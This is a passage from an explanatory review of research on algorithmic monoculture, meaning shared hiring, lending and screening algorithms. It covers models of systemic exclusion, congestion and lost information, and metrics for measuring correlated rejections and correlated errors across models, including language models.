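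The reply assumes that the information behind the rankings changes quickly and that people without jobs can change it. Pymetrics reused test results for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even different models would give an applicant similar results throughout that time if they put similar weight on the same test data. That is long enough to matter, since the research they cite links extended unemployment to depleted savings and worse physical and mental health. Hedden and Raghavan give recent job performance as an example of information that changes, but people can show it only if they have a job. A gap in employment could hold someone back under either system, although under polyculture some employers might give it less weight.

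### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan have heard two objections about agency in conversation but have not seen either in print. One is that monoculture gives applicants too little control. An applicant rejected by one employer can normally improve their application before trying the next, but this doesn't help if later employers reuse the first employer's score. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature of monoculture, since a better shared algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as education.

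They also doubt that all the control people have under polyculture is worth protecting. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications improves an applicant's prospects under polyculture, because each one produces a new estimate of the applicant, but makes no difference under monoculture. Richer people can usually afford more applications. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, which many American colleges accept, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that rewarding effort can sometimes favour disadvantaged people instead, as when unemployed people have more time to spend on applications.

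The other objection is that monoculture gives applicants too much control, because everyone can learn to beat a single test. Raghavan's earlier work with Kleinberg partly supports this. In their model, gaming one measure raises the score on that measure a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming is therefore most worthwhile when there is only one measure. But an applicant under polyculture might also do best by picking one firm and gaming its algorithm. Combining many algorithms into one average score would make gaming less worthwhile.

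Monoculture can give some people more control and others less. Hedden and Raghavan describe a system in which half of colleges accept only the SAT, an American admissions test, and the other half accept only its rival, the ACT. If every college accepts both, students can choose the test that suits them and still apply anywhere. But students with the time and money to prepare for both tests lose an advantage, because doing so no longer lets them apply to a second group of colleges with less competition.

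These replies assume that applicants know what the shared algorithm rewards and can act on it. Pymetrics sold something close to the strict version that Hedden and Raghavan call a caricature.

### Decisions without a fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan consider a case where every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people would get jobs under polyculture, but Hedden and Raghavan say this is only because the example assumes more jobs. Without evidence, they see no reason to expect polyculture to lower the unemployment rate substantially.

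That is a good answer for jobs, but many automated decisions involve no limited supply, so refusing one person does not free up a place for anyone else. In these cases, a shared algorithm can exclude more people. Suppose A, B and C want bank accounts, and each of two banks refuses whichever of the three it trusts least. If the banks share an algorithm, one person always ends up with no account, and C's risk is one third. If their rankings are unrelated, C goes without an account only if both banks rank C last, so the risk falls to one ninth.

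Some of the extra people who get accounts when banks use different systems are fraudsters. Suppose each bank's system catches 90% of fraudsters. If ten banks share one system, a fraudster who tries all ten has a 10% chance of getting an account. If each bank uses a different system and their mistakes are independent, the chance is about 65%. Different systems make it less likely that an honest person is refused everywhere, but they also give fraudsters more chances to be accepted, and banks might respond by tightening their thresholds.

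Besides a fixed supply of places, the argument requires that no one can take more than one. Hedden and Raghavan concede this with the example of film awards. The number of awards is fixed, but every jury could honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the effect, since viewers would lose interest in ceremonies that all had the same winner.

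| Decision | What limits the number accepted | Can one person take several? | Does more agreement leave more people with nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or college place | The number of places | Usually not | No, if every place is filled |
| Job interview | Each employer's interview slots | Yes | Yes |
| Rented home | The number of homes | Rarely | Only if landlords leave homes empty |
| Loan | The lender's funds, or the risk it will accept | Yes, within limits | Only if risk is the limit |
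| Insurance | Mostly the risk the insurer will accept | Rarely for the same risk | Yes, in most cases |
| Fraud flag or account ban | No quota | Yes | Yes |

Interviews matter most for the dispute with Creel, whose argument concerns screening. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines systemic exclusion as getting no interview from any firm, where each firm interviews the top quarter of its own ranking. If the rankings are unrelated, the share of applicants excluded by *n* firms is 0.75 to the power *n*, or about 6% for ten firms, compared with 75% if all ten share a ranking. The paper notes that this measure does not reflect that each applicant can work for only one firm. Hedden and Raghavan would add that interviews matter mainly as a route to a job. Even so, their step from the extreme case to milder ones is doubtful. A few people can collect most of the interviews but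 not most of the jobs, so sharing a screen and leaving the final choice to people is not just a weaker version of sharing a complete ranking.

Lending is the hardest case to classify. Hedden and Raghavan argue that, to a first approximation, lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt, so monoculture should not exclude more people from credit. They offer no lending data to support this. Their argument would hold for a small lender that always lends all the money it has. A bank that approves every loan it expects to be profitable, and can raise more money when it finds more good borrowers, applies a threshold. If such banks share a credit model and it wrongly marks someone as a bad risk, the money need not go to another borrower, and total lending may be lower.

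Rented homes are more like jobs when housing is scarce, because a home refused to one tenant soon goes to another. When housing is plentiful, landlords who use the same tenant score may leave a home empty rather than accept a tenant with a low score. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields are structured so differently. The number of jobs can also change over time, and Peng and Garg note that their model leaves out later effects, such as whether better matches between workers and firms lead to more positions.

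### Vacancies that stay empty

Hedden and Raghavan's argument also assumes that when one candidate is unavailable, the employer moves on to the next until it fills the job. They mention in a footnote that this may fail if firms pursue the same candidates. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) examine this congestion in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their model, every firm sees the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool, and it makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers picks one at random, and there is no second round.

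In one of their examples, two firms can each interview 200 of 1,000 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and anyone who passes one interview also passes the other, they hire about 180 people in total. If they divide the top 400 between them instead, they hire about 320. Sharing a score therefore leaves about 140 more people without work, even though the firms hold the same number of interviews.

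The loss grows when many firms each have few interviews. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, firms that choose strategically hire almost *N* times as many people as firms that all interview the top scorers, where *N* is the number of firms. When each can interview nearly everyone, the difference disappears. Baek and colleagues compare two ways of using a shared score, not monoculture with polyculture, so these ratios do not measure the loss from monoculture. But firms with different rankings would spread their interviews over more people even without choosing strategically.

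Firms that share a score have a reason to interview different applicants, since an interview is wasted if the applicant then takes another job. A firm might do best to interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, and leave the second to its rivals. To decide, it needs to know how many other firms are interviewing each applicant, which it can learn only slowly from its own records. If 10% of interviews lead to a hire in one group of applicants and 15% in another, the firm would need 162 interviews from each to pick the group with the higher rate with 90% confidence, and its rivals would have to keep their strategies unchanged in the meantime. Baek and colleagues conclude that firms are unlikely to solve this problem unless the hiring platform tells them how much competition there is for each applicant.

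Firms that need more staff could also interview more people. Baek and colleagues show that firms chasing the same top scorers can reach a given number of hires this way, but the total number of interviews they need rises in proportion to the number of firms. Congestion would then waste interviews without reducing the number of people hired. Employers can also return to the applicant pool when a search fails. Baek and colleagues place real hiring somewhere between their single round and the endless rounds of offers that would fill every place, so their model shows how the number of jobs filled can fall, but not how often it does.

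New York City's high schools show that congestion can be severe even when the number of places is known in advance. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) examines the system the city used before it coordinated its schools' offers. A third of applicants had no school after the main round, and officials later placed them in less desirable ones. Uncoordinated offers caused this congestion, rather than a shared algorithm, but employers would face a similar problem if they crowded around the same candidates.

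Places can also stay empty because people apply to only a few of them. School lotteries are a close comparison. A city can draw one random number per student for all schools, which resembles monoculture, or let each school hold its own draw. In a single lottery, a student with a bad number may lose at every school on a short list while a school they did not list has room. *Short Lists in Centralized Clearinghouses* (Arnosti, 2015) found that when lists are short, more matches form if preferences are independent than if everyone agrees on who is most attractive. But *Lottery Design for School Choice* (Arnosti, 2023) showed that which kind of lottery places more students depends on how the lengths of their lists vary. Roughly, separate lotteries place more students when most lists are of similar length, and a single lottery places more when many students have very short lists and a few have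 very long ones.

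## The view that the main cost is lost information

Some computer scientists and economists object to monoculture because the wrong people may be selected, even if every place is filled. When ten employers each assess an applicant, they produce ten pieces of evidence about that person, but when they all buy the same score, they have only one. The missing evidence can make hiring worse even if the shared score is unbiased.

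In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an accurate shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. Earlier warnings mostly concerned sudden shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who extended the farming comparison to lenders, whose converging methods of credit assessment failed when economic conditions changed. That comparison suggests that an accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times and is dangerous only when conditions change.

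### Two firms and a more accurate ranking

The model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would get the same one, whereas their private rankings have independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on the ranking it chose.

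Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard formula that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each such mistake divides the probability of a private ranking by 2 and that of the shared ranking by 2.2. A private ranking then puts A first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, before the firm knows whether it will choose first.

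| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and get 1.239 each, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have got if neither had bought it.

The shared ranking helps whichever firm hires first, raising the average value of its hire from 1.429 to 1.478. But the firm that hires second has to take the second candidate on the same list, and its average falls from 1.054 to 1.000, no better than picking one of the three at random. With its own ranking, the second firm would have judged the two remaining candidates afresh and might have corrected the first firm's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. It can hire the top two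 candidates from one meeting, or hire the top candidate and meet again the next day to rank the rest afresh. Under the conditions of their theorem, meeting again gives a better second hire on average.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose and that will leave them worse off. They liken this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey. Their proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

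The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but some other standard models do not. In the Plackett-Luce model, the firm that hires second does equally well with the shared ranking and with an equally accurate private one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss in the table is 0.2%, and it occurs only if the shared ranking puts A first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival buys the ranking prefers its own evaluator, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the ranking. The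 model therefore proves that a better algorithm can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does.

When both firms buy the shared ranking, the risk that candidate A, the best of the three, gets no job rises from 11.6% to 12.4%. The risk rises even though the shared ranking puts A last less often than each private ranking does, 12.4% of the time against 14.3%. With private rankings, the other firm may still hire A if one firm's evaluator misjudges A, but a mistake in the shared ranking affects both firms.

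### The best of many scores

The advantage of independent judgements can be much larger when there are many employers. Peng and Garg show this with the matching model behind the fixed-places argument, in which all employers end up with the same cutoff. An applicant under polyculture therefore gets a job if their highest score is above it. If *v* is the applicant's true value, *X* the noise, or random error, in a score and *P* the cutoff, the two conditions for getting a job are:

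- monoculture: *v* + *X* > *P*
- polyculture: *v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₘ) > *P*′, where *m* is the number of employers and *P*′ is higher than *P*

Peng and Garg simulate a market with 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Under monoculture, the cutoff in this market is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a job equals their value, so an applicant with a value of 0.9 has a 90% chance and one with a value of 0.3 has a 30% chance. On average, 125 of the best 500 applicants get no job, and weaker applicants take their places.

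With 25 employers under polyculture, the cutoff rises to about 0.96, and only about 14 of the best 500 miss out. An applicant worth 0.9 will almost certainly score above the cutoff with at least one employer, while one worth less than 0.46 cannot. A shared score with half as much noise would still leave out about 62 of the best 500.

Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of employers grows, the chance of a job approaches 1 for applicants above a certain value and 0 for those below it. The threshold is the one that perfectly informed employers would choose, even if each employer's scores are very noisy and the employers share no information. A strong applicant whom one employer underrates needs only one other employer to recognise their value. Weaker applicants lose the chance of a job that a shared score, too high by luck, would have given them.

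This assumes that everyone applies to every employer. When some people apply to more employers than others, the extra applications improve their chances under polyculture, so employers find it harder to tell a strong applicant who applied to three firms from a weaker one who applied to 25. Employers then reject some strong applicants who could not apply widely.

### Rare, very large errors

The result also depends on how often employers greatly overrate someone. With 25 employers and noise that cannot exceed 0.5, nearly everyone's highest score includes noise close to that limit, so differences between people's highest scores mostly reflect differences in their value. The same happens with any noise that has an upper limit, and with normally distributed (bell curve) noise. Roughly, this requires the chance of a large error to fall faster than exponentially as the error grows.

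Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove the opposite result for long-tailed noise, where very large errors are less rare. Noise is long-tailed if, once it is above some very high level, it is almost certain to be above that level plus any fixed amount. With many employers, the cutoff becomes so high that only an enormous overestimate can reach it, and a strong applicant is hardly more likely to receive one than a weak applicant. In the limit, polyculture gives every applicant the same chance of a job, equal to the number of jobs divided by the number of applicants. A single shared score does better because it still contains some information.

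Exponential noise lies between the two cases. When Peng and Garg simulated it, adding employers made little difference to who got a job. Both their limit results apply to any large group of employers that agree on what makes a good applicant, even if other employers in the market want something different.

To explain the contrast, Peng and Garg imagine students who take many tests. Averaging each student's results would identify the most able students under quite general conditions, but a market in effect ranks students by their best result. That works well only if luck can raise a score by a limited amount.

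A strong applicant wrongly rejected because of a shared score would therefore almost certainly find a job in a large market with well-behaved noise. If the noise were long-tailed and there were jobs for half the applicants, her chance would be 50%, the same as everyone else's. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures which kind of noise real employers' evaluations contain.

### A first-choice job or none

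Under monoculture, as in the earlier two-employer example, everyone who finds work gets their first choice. Peng and Garg show that many strong applicants also face a greater risk of getting no job at all. In the market with 25 employers, an applicant worth 0.9 has a 90% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Under polyculture, the same applicant is almost certain to find a job but has only a 44% chance of getting their first choice. The more they fear unemployment, the more reason they have to prefer polyculture.

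Peng and Garg prove that no applicant is less likely to get their first choice under monoculture if the shared and separate scores are equally noisy. If the separate scores were much more accurate, the best applicants could do better under polyculture in both respects. Partial sharing also gets more applicants their first choice. Castera and colleagues show that when decision-makers agree more about one group, more people in every group get their first choice.

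These gains go to people who find jobs. In their simulations, Peng and Garg measure applicants' welfare by how highly hired applicants rank their employers on average, which leaves out anyone without a job. A strong applicant rejected because of the shared score does not benefit from other people's better matches.

### Candidates whom nobody tries again

Over time, employers learn from the people they hire, but they learn nothing about the people they reject. Hedden and Raghavan, who reject the argument about systemic exclusion, consider this loss of information perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They describe a hiring platform on which the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile. The platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the profile, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. If recruiters met people at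 separate career fairs and conferences, some might discover that person.

Hedden and Raghavan study this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler sees only the result of the machine they play. A greedy gambler always plays the machine with the best record so far, so they may permanently abandon the better machine after an early run of bad luck.

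Hedden and Raghavan's theorem concerns two machines that each pay either 1 or 0. Everyone starts with the same few results from each machine and then plays greedily. Under monoculture, each player sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, the players are split into several groups and see only their own group's results. The system fails if, at the end, someone who saw all the results still could not tell which machine is better. They prove that, after enough plays, monoculture is more likely to fail.

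The proof relies on each group eventually settling on one machine permanently. Suppose that, given the starting results, a group has probability *p* of settling on the worse machine. Monoculture has only one group, so its long-run chance of failure is *p*. With *k* separate groups, if at least one settles on each machine, results for both keep accumulating and reveal which is better. Polyculture therefore fails in the long run only if every group settles on the worse machine, which has probability *p* to the power *k*. If *p* is 20%, five groups reduce the chance of failure to about 0.03%.

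Success in this sense does not require every group to change its behaviour. A group that has settled on the worse machine keeps playing it, even if another group's records would show the mistake. Under polyculture, another employer is therefore more likely to discover someone whom several employers have wrongly rejected, but those that rejected her may never learn of their mistake.

Hiring differs from the slot machines because two firms cannot employ the same person. Firms that share a ranking still have to hire people further down it, and so learn about more of them. To test whether this offsets the lost information, Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 100 candidates over 200 rounds. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the available person they expected to perform best, and then every firm saw how all the hires had performed. Polyculture did better than monoculture for every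 number of firms they tried. The people hired performed better in total, and the final records identified the best candidates more accurately.

Some of that advantage comes from having more data. Under polyculture, each firm started with its own five observations of every candidate, while under monoculture all firms shared a single set of five. Ten firms under polyculture would therefore start with 50 observations of each candidate, rather than five. The simulation shows the benefit of separate evaluations that bring in new evidence, but it does not distinguish the effect of disagreement from that of extra information.

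A shared algorithm can also explore, by favouring candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, who tested this with interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. Their exploring algorithm chose a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that selected only on estimated quality. Hedden and Raghavan attribute this to greater uncertainty about minority candidates. However, employers may not want such an algorithm, because they bear the cost of an unsuccessful hire while others benefit from what the algorithm learns.

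They give two reasons to expect some exploration anyway. Large platforms, including LinkedIn, already experiment by showing results they rate lower. Other research on bandits has found that small amounts of randomness, or a minority of users who ignore the recommendations, can provide enough exploration. Either could give someone a second chance after an early mistake, without employers needing separate algorithms.

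### Mistakes that separate employers share

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that separate evaluators make independent errors, as do Peng and Garg. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is implausible for both people and algorithms. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Algorithms often learn from overlapping data and read the same CVs. Researchers have measured how often language models from different companies make the same mistakes.

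In Peng and Garg's model, each employer's error could be the sum of a part shared by all employers and a part specific to that employer. Having many employers would then remove only the specific part. If a candidate's accent lowers her score by the same amount at every firm, applying to more firms will not make up for it. The published comparisons therefore show the best case for polyculture, and its advantage in a real market depends on how much of each employer's error is specific to that employer.

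### What competition can correct

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must use the shared score with one where none does. In practice, a firm can choose whether to use it. If all its rivals rely on one algorithm, it can profit by finding good people the algorithm missed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this incentive limits the damage from monoculture.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculate how large the damage can be. They extend Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model to any number of firms, which can choose among any number of shared and private rankings. They find that when each firm chooses in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half the highest total that any combination of choices could achieve.

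The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best combination of choices. When firms act in their own interest, some of these people may already have been hired by another firm, while others are still available. If those already hired account for at least half of the best total, the self-interested outcome is worth at least half of the best because it includes them. Otherwise, those still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use under the best combination and, on average, hire someone at least as good as the person it would have hired there. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' actual choices must already be worth more than half of the best total.

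The bound assumes that no candidate has negative value and that, with everyone else's position held fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings can break the second assumption without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a looser bound for limited bias. If the wrong order is at most twice as likely as the right one, the best possible total is at most five times the total that self-interested firms reach. Without the first assumption, no bound of this kind is possible. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already noted that if some hires cost a firm more than they contribute, monoculture can turn a positive total into a negative one.

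Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the option of monoculture can do only modest harm when firms choose freely. But a factor of two still allows half the total value of the hires to be lost. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss can come arbitrarily close to half. Their artificial example has many firms and a huge pool of candidates, only two of whom have any value. One ranking always identifies the better of the two but orders everyone else at random. Another always places both near the top. If every firm used the second ranking, both valuable candidates would be hired, but each firm has a slightly better chance of a good hire with the first, so usually only one is hired. Both rankings are shared, so the loss comes from the firms' self-interest rather than from sharing itself.

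The bound also compares only the options that firms have. If every vendor sold the same ranking and firms had no other way to judge people, the ratio would be 1 even if the ranking were poor. Because the bound concerns the total value of the people hired, it guarantees nothing to any particular applicant. Competition will help an applicant wrongly rejected because of the shared ranking only if another firm can evaluate her separately and expects to gain by doing so. The firms in the two-firm example could evaluate applicants separately and still chose the shared ranking.

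### Combining the separate models

The most direct way to recover the lost information is to use an ensemble, an algorithm that combines the scores of several models into a single score that every employer uses. An ensemble could reproduce polyculture exactly by giving each applicant the highest score they received from any of the models. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that taking the highest score often wastes evidence; when the noise is normally distributed, the average is better.

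They tested this in two simulated markets with 1,000 candidates. In one, each firm hired one person in turn. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and a matching procedure took account of candidates' preferences among employers. The candidates' values followed a normal distribution, and the standard deviation of the noise was half that of the values. The ensemble, which averaged the firms' scores, selected the best candidates in both markets. Polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary shared score did worse.

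Averaging ten independent scores reduces the noise by about two thirds and gives every employer the benefit of all ten evaluations, whereas under polyculture each employer sees only its own. In the simulation of hiring over many rounds, an ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial observations also led to much better total performance than polyculture, and it was about as good at identifying the best candidates by the end. These results support sharing information rather than keeping it separate, provided someone has collected it.

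Combining the information that separate algorithms use may be too expensive. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of one algorithm that uses a personality test and another that uses social media posts. Each source may add little once the other is available, so a central developer might not pay to collect both. Combining the judgements of human hiring managers would be harder still, because the developer would have to ask every manager for an opinion on every candidate, and employers usually buy an algorithm to avoid that work.

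An ensemble would wrongly reject fewer people than a single model of the same quality as those it combines. If only one model underrated an applicant because of a quirk, averaging the scores would offset much of the mistake. But an ensemble is still a monoculture. If most of its models underrated her, every employer would see the same low score, including those whose own model had rated her highly.

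## How rejection by every decision-maker is measured

The three views of systemic exclusion differ partly on facts, such as how often every employer rejects the same person and how much of this is due to shared models. Researchers cannot answer either question from one employer's records, so they need a table that follows the same people across decision-makers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker, where 1 marks a failure and 0 a success. Anyone with a 1 in every column has experienced systemic rejection.

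### The rate and the ratio

The simplest measure is the systemic rejection rate, *S*, which is the share of applicants whom every decision-maker rejected. If 1,000 people each apply to the same three employers and all three reject the same 200, *S* is 20%.

This rate depends heavily on how strict the employers are, so it is a poor guide to whether they tend to reject the same people. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues corrected for strictness by dividing the observed rate by the independence baseline. They called the result a measure of homogenization:

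*H* = *S* / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ)

Here *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the separate rejection rates of the *k* decision-makers. If three employers each reject half of their applicants and their decisions are independent, 12.5% of applicants should be rejected by all three, so an observed rate of 20% gives a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 means that the observed rate equals the rate expected under independence, and a ratio of 0 means that no applicant was rejected by every decision-maker.

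Toups and colleagues extend the independence baseline to every possible number of rejections. They use the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of heads when coins with different biases are tossed. Suppose three employers reject 20%, 50% and 80% of applicants. If they decide independently, 8% of people get no rejections, 42% get one, 42% get two and 8% get three. If the employers favour and reject the same people, more applicants than this will get zero or three rejections, and fewer will get one or two. Using the average rejection rate of 50% for all three employers would raise the expected share of people with three rejections from 8% to 12.5%, which could hide a real excess.

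Job seekers also apply to different positions. In their 2026 study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for each applicant from the rejection rates of the positions they applied to, then averaged the baselines. Suppose half of applicants each apply to three positions with an 80% rejection rate, and the other half each apply to three with a 20% rejection rate. The baselines for the two halves are 51.2% and 0.8%, which average 26%. A researcher who used only the overall rejection rate of 50% would expect 12.5% of applicants to be rejected everywhere, and might mistake the effect of high rejection rates at some positions for the effect of a shared model.

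### Applicants who differ

This baseline corrects for differences between positions but not for differences between people. Suppose everyone applies to the same three employers, which decide independently and share no model. Half of the applicants have an 80% chance of rejection at each employer, and the other half have a 20% chance. Each employer rejects half of its applicants overall, so the baseline is 12.5%. But 51.2% of the weaker half and 0.8% of the stronger half are rejected by all three employers. That is 26% of all applicants, so the ratio is about 2.1.

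The excess arises because a rejection is evidence about the applicant. About 80% of the people one employer rejects belong to the weaker half, so the next employer will reject 68% of everyone the first rejected, instead of 50%. The effect grows with the number of applications. With ten employers, 5.4% of all applicants would be rejected by every one, against a baseline of 0.1%, a ratio of about 55.

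A ratio above 1 therefore shows that decisions are correlated, but not why. The weaker half might lack skills that every employer needs, or they might be good workers with an accent that every hiring manager marks down. A shared model might also cause the pattern. The numbers would be the same in all three cases.

Toups and colleagues also describe a baseline that allows for such differences. They assume that a fraction α of cases are hard for every model and the rest are easy. A model with an average failure rate of *f* then fails at these rates:

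- hard cases: (1 + Δ) × *f*
- easy cases: (1 − αΔ/(1 − α)) × *f*

If half of the cases are hard and Δ is 0.6, an average failure rate of 50% becomes 80% on the hard cases and 20% on the rest, as in the example. The expected rate of systemic rejection rises to 26%, and the excess disappears.

Toups and colleagues nevertheless keep plain independence as their main baseline because they think hardness depends on who is judging. A case may be hard for one class of models and easy for another, or for people. If every model learns from the same flawed data to mark down the Williams College graduate in Creel and Hellman's example, she is a hard case for those models, and a baseline that adjusted for hardness would treat her exclusion as expected. Toups and colleagues add that systemic failure can do serious damage whether or not hardness explains it. That is a good reason to report the systemic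 rejection rate itself, but it does not make a rate above the independence baseline evidence about shared models.

### Ceilings and small numbers

The ratio also has an upper limit, which falls as employers become stricter. The share of people whom every employer rejects cannot exceed the rejection rate of the most lenient employer. The table shows this limit for three employers with equal rejection rates.

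| Each employer rejects | Expected to fail everywhere if independent | Fail everywhere if all three reject the same people | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 80% | 1.56 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 90% | 1.23 |

A ratio of 1.2 would mean almost complete overlap among employers that reject 90% of applicants, but very little among employers that reject 10%. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues considered dividing *S* by the lowest of the separate rejection rates instead. That ratio always equals 1 when the overlap is complete, but its value under independence varies with the rejection rates.

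Another option is to subtract the baseline instead of dividing by it, but this can rank two cases in the opposite order. An observed rate of 3% and a baseline of 1% give a ratio of 3 and a difference of two percentage points, while rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of only 1.5 but a difference of ten points. Toups and colleagues found such a reversal with photographs of facial expressions that ten people had labelled. The difference between the observed and baseline rates was larger for images the labellers disagreed about more, but the ratio was largest where they disagreed least.

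Both versions become unstable when few people fail everywhere. If 10,000 people apply and the baseline is 0.1%, independence predicts ten systemic rejections, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from four to 16, which would give a ratio between 0.4 and 1.6. Bommasani and colleagues had to drop two image tasks (spotting eyeglasses and neckties) from one of their 2022 experiments because the models made so few mistakes that they failed nobody on all four tasks. Even large datasets on real applicants can contain few such people. The pymetrics data cover 3.4 million people, but only 522 of them applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of those (4%) failed everywhere.

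### Groups and individuals

Sometimes researchers cannot link one person's applications, because of privacy rules or because the employers saw different people. Bommasani and colleagues proposed group versions of the ratio for such cases. These use each group's rejection rate at each employer, and so test whether employers tend to reject the same groups:

*H*(group) = Σ *W*(*g*) × *r*₁(*g*) × … × *r*ₖ(*g*) / (*r*₁ × … × *r*ₖ)

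The sum is over groups, where *r*₁(*g*) is the first employer's rejection rate for group *g* and *W*(*g*) is that group's weight. The "average" version weights larger groups more, the "uniform" version weights all groups equally, and the "worst" version counts only the group with the highest rate of systemic rejection.

The choice of weights can change the conclusion. Suppose two employers each reject 20% of a group that makes up 90% of applicants, and 60% of a minority that makes up the other 10%. The worst-group ratio is 6.3 and the uniform ratio is 3.5, but the average ratio is 0.76, which suggests less overlap than chance would produce. The average version multiplies each group's share of applicants at one employer by its share at the other, so the minority's weight falls from 10% to about 1%.

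Group rates can also be the same when individual outcomes differ. Suppose there are four applicants, two from each of two groups, and two employers that each reject one person from each group. If both employers reject the same two people, half of the applicants are rejected everywhere and the individual ratio is 2. The ratio is 0 if no applicant is rejected by both. All three group ratios equal 1 in either case, since each employer rejects half of each group.

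### Errors, rejections and pairs of models

A "failure" in these formulas can be either a mistake or a rejection. When a task has a known answer, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant, researchers can count mistakes. Hiring usually has no agreed answer, so they count rejections, including those of unsuitable people. Mistakes include wrongful acceptances, so an unqualified applicant whom every model accepts would count as a systemic failure even though nobody has excluded them.

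Studies of language models often use multiple-choice tests and compare two models at a time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* calculates how often two models chose the same answer on the questions they both got wrong. If all wrong answers were equally likely to be chosen, two unrelated models would agree on 1/(*n* − 1) of these questions, where *n* is the number of options. That is one third for questions with four options, and 12.7% for the paper's other test, where most questions have ten. This measure is not useful for accept-or-reject decisions, because two models that are both wrong about an applicant must have made the same choice.

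Some wrong answers are usually more attractive than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 80% of mistaken responses and the others attract 10% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a separate chance baseline for each question.

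For CVs, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures the correlation between models' residuals. A residual is a model's rating of how well a CV fits a job minus a human's rating of the same pair. A positive correlation means that two models tend to overrate and underrate the same candidates relative to the human. The paper acknowledges that such ratings are subjective. If the human rates a candidate too low, both models appear to rate the candidate too high, so the residuals can be correlated even when the models' errors are not. If the human's errors vary as much as each model's and all the errors are unrelated, the correlation of the residuals is 0.5.

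Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity across all questions while adjusting for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models that are right half the time. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this but treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, addresses both problems:

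- observed agreement: for each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average the totals over all questions
- chance agreement: *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × the average of 1/(*n* − 1), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer
- CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

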